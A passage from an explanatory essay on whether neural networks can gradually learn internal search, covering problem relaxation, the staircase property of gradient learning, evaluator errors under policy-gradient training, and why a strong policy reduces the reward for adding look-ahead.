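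*What's General-Purpose Search* answers that the objection relies on too narrow a view of search, as generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might find a gap in their calendar, pick a shop near where they'll be then, and work out the details later, without ever listing possible trips. The post describes this as *problem relaxation*, which means ignoring most of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem, and using the answer as a guide to the full one. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit. Such guides depend more on the environment than on the goal, so a network can reuse them for many goals, including the smaller goals within a plan.

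This is the strongest version of the case for gradual assembly, because the parts it describes are useful before they form a search. The straight-line distance to the exit is an evaluator. An agent that always steps closer to the exit will get out of an open maze faster than one that wanders at random, though it may get stuck in dead ends. A path-finding algorithm can later use the same distance to decide where to look first. According to the post, ability may jump suddenly when a network that already has many such heuristics learns a general way to search with them.

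*Searching for Searching for Search* lists ten possible substeps of search, including generating options, scoring them, ranking them without scores, modifying them and merging several into one. Each could begin as a rough heuristic, and together they could approximate search more closely as they accumulate. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* takes a middle position based on how people play games. Years of play, often including slow analysis, give a player quick heuristics that approximate the results of a search without carrying one out. Current networks may have learned similar heuristics. If so, there may be no clear point at which search begins, and so no single barrier for training to overcome.

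*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) proves that a form of gradient-based training learns certain functions efficiently in this gradual way, by combining simple features into more complex ones. The inputs are each +1 or −1, and the functions are staircases such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term multiplies the one before it by one more input. A learner can find x₁ first, then build x₁x₂ from it, then x₁x₂x₃. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, no function of only one or two of the inputs correlates with it, so training does not reward partial progress.

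The assembly argument assumes that search resembles the lone product. The covariance result suggests that evaluation is a first stair, and later stairs are plausible too, since looking one reply ahead in chess prevents the simplest blunders and each further move of lookahead prevents more. But nobody has proved that learned search has this staircase structure, and the theorem covers only one particular layer-by-layer training method.

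The network's architecture affects how large each step toward search is. NicholasKees and janus point out that a layer in a transformer can't pass information back to itself. To evaluate positions at several stages of one forward pass, the network has to learn a separate copy of the evaluator for each stage. The Sokoban networks run the same layers repeatedly, so they can reuse one mechanism. A language model that writes out its reasoning has a similar advantage, because the same weights process every new token and the text serves as memory.

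*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that small transformers can learn to search in a single pass if their training examples have the right distribution. The model is given a graph and has to name the next node on a path to a given goal. A next node is correct if the goal can be reached from it, so this search needs only a yes-or-no test of each node, not an estimate of returns. A learned value estimate may therefore be a common first step towards search, but it isn't always necessary.

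*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that planning ability in language models comes in degrees. It studies Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and finds that larger ones are better at planning words in advance. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" represents that word early enough to write "an" instead of "a" before it. However, the study compares finished models of different sizes rather than stages of training, and preparing for one word doesn't require comparing it with others.

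The essay *social agency* questions the popular story in which reflexes turn into heuristics and heuristics into a general planner. It argues that agents acquire sophisticated planning by learning it for themselves rather than through a process they have no access to. If so, a model may learn to search partly through the text it reads and writes, where it can copy a whole method at once. The small-steps problem would then matter less for language models than for an agent that starts with random weights.

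### An evaluator that works greedily but misleads a search

An evaluator trained only through its effect on immediate choices may be a poor basis for search. In the formula k·π(a)·A(a), the changes to the estimates in a situation add up to zero, because advantages average zero under the policy. Training therefore adjusts the differences between estimates but not their overall level. An agent could add 0.2 to every estimate in one situation and subtract 0.2 from every estimate in another without changing any of its greedy choices.

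These errors would harm a search, since it compares estimates from different situations. Suppose the best continuation is worth 0.7 after one move and 0.5 after another. If the estimates after the first move are 0.2 too low and those after the second are 0.2 too high, the search scores the moves at 0.5 and 0.7 and picks the wrong one. Like any player that maximises over noisy estimates, it will also tend to favour overrated actions.

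The severity of this problem depends on how the evaluator learned. A loss that compares predictions with actual returns corrects the level of the predictions in every situation. This may be why LGammon's evaluator worked well in a two-ply search although it had trained without one. MuZero's value head also learned from returns but failed when a search tried every action, so training on returns does not guarantee that an evaluator will work in a search.

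These errors need not stop a search from developing. Suppose the network starts to predict roughly where each action leads, and computes a second estimate q₂(a) from the best score available there. If this estimate feeds weakly into the policy, the initial gain in reward is again a covariance, Cov(q₂, Q), so even a slight positive correlation with Q is enough. Once q₂ affects choices, errors in the level reduce reward, and training can correct them. The network needs the evaluator's scores to rank actions using its rough predictions. But if the errors are large enough to cancel the correlation, training will not strengthen the connection from q₂ to the policy until something else improves the estimates.

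### A policy good enough not to need search

Once the policy chooses well, training can also stop favoring further improvements such as search. Accurate estimates gain 0.04 per unit of k when the policy chooses the better of the two actions half the time. The gain falls to 0.0144 when it chooses that action 90% of the time and to 0.0016 at 99%, because there is less left to improve. The gain from any look-ahead the network might add shrinks for the same reason.

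In Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon tests, rollouts removed a larger share of TD-Gammon's error than of the random player's. But training responds to the amount of reward gained, and rollouts gained about twenty times less for TD-Gammon. A good evaluator therefore reduces the reward from adding search, even though it makes search easier to build.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics that training has worked out in advance. They also note that developers typically use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which makes it efficient to do most of the computation during training. This argument is weaker for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

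How much pressure remains to learn search depends on how often the policy's heuristics fail. In Atari games, MuZero played well from its policy head alone, so a network trained on them may never gain much from searching internally. In Go and in long chess combinations, networks without an outside search still make serious mistakes after millions of training games. Sokoban combines new levels with moves that can't be undone, and at least in that game, networks learned to plan even though they had a workable policy early in training.
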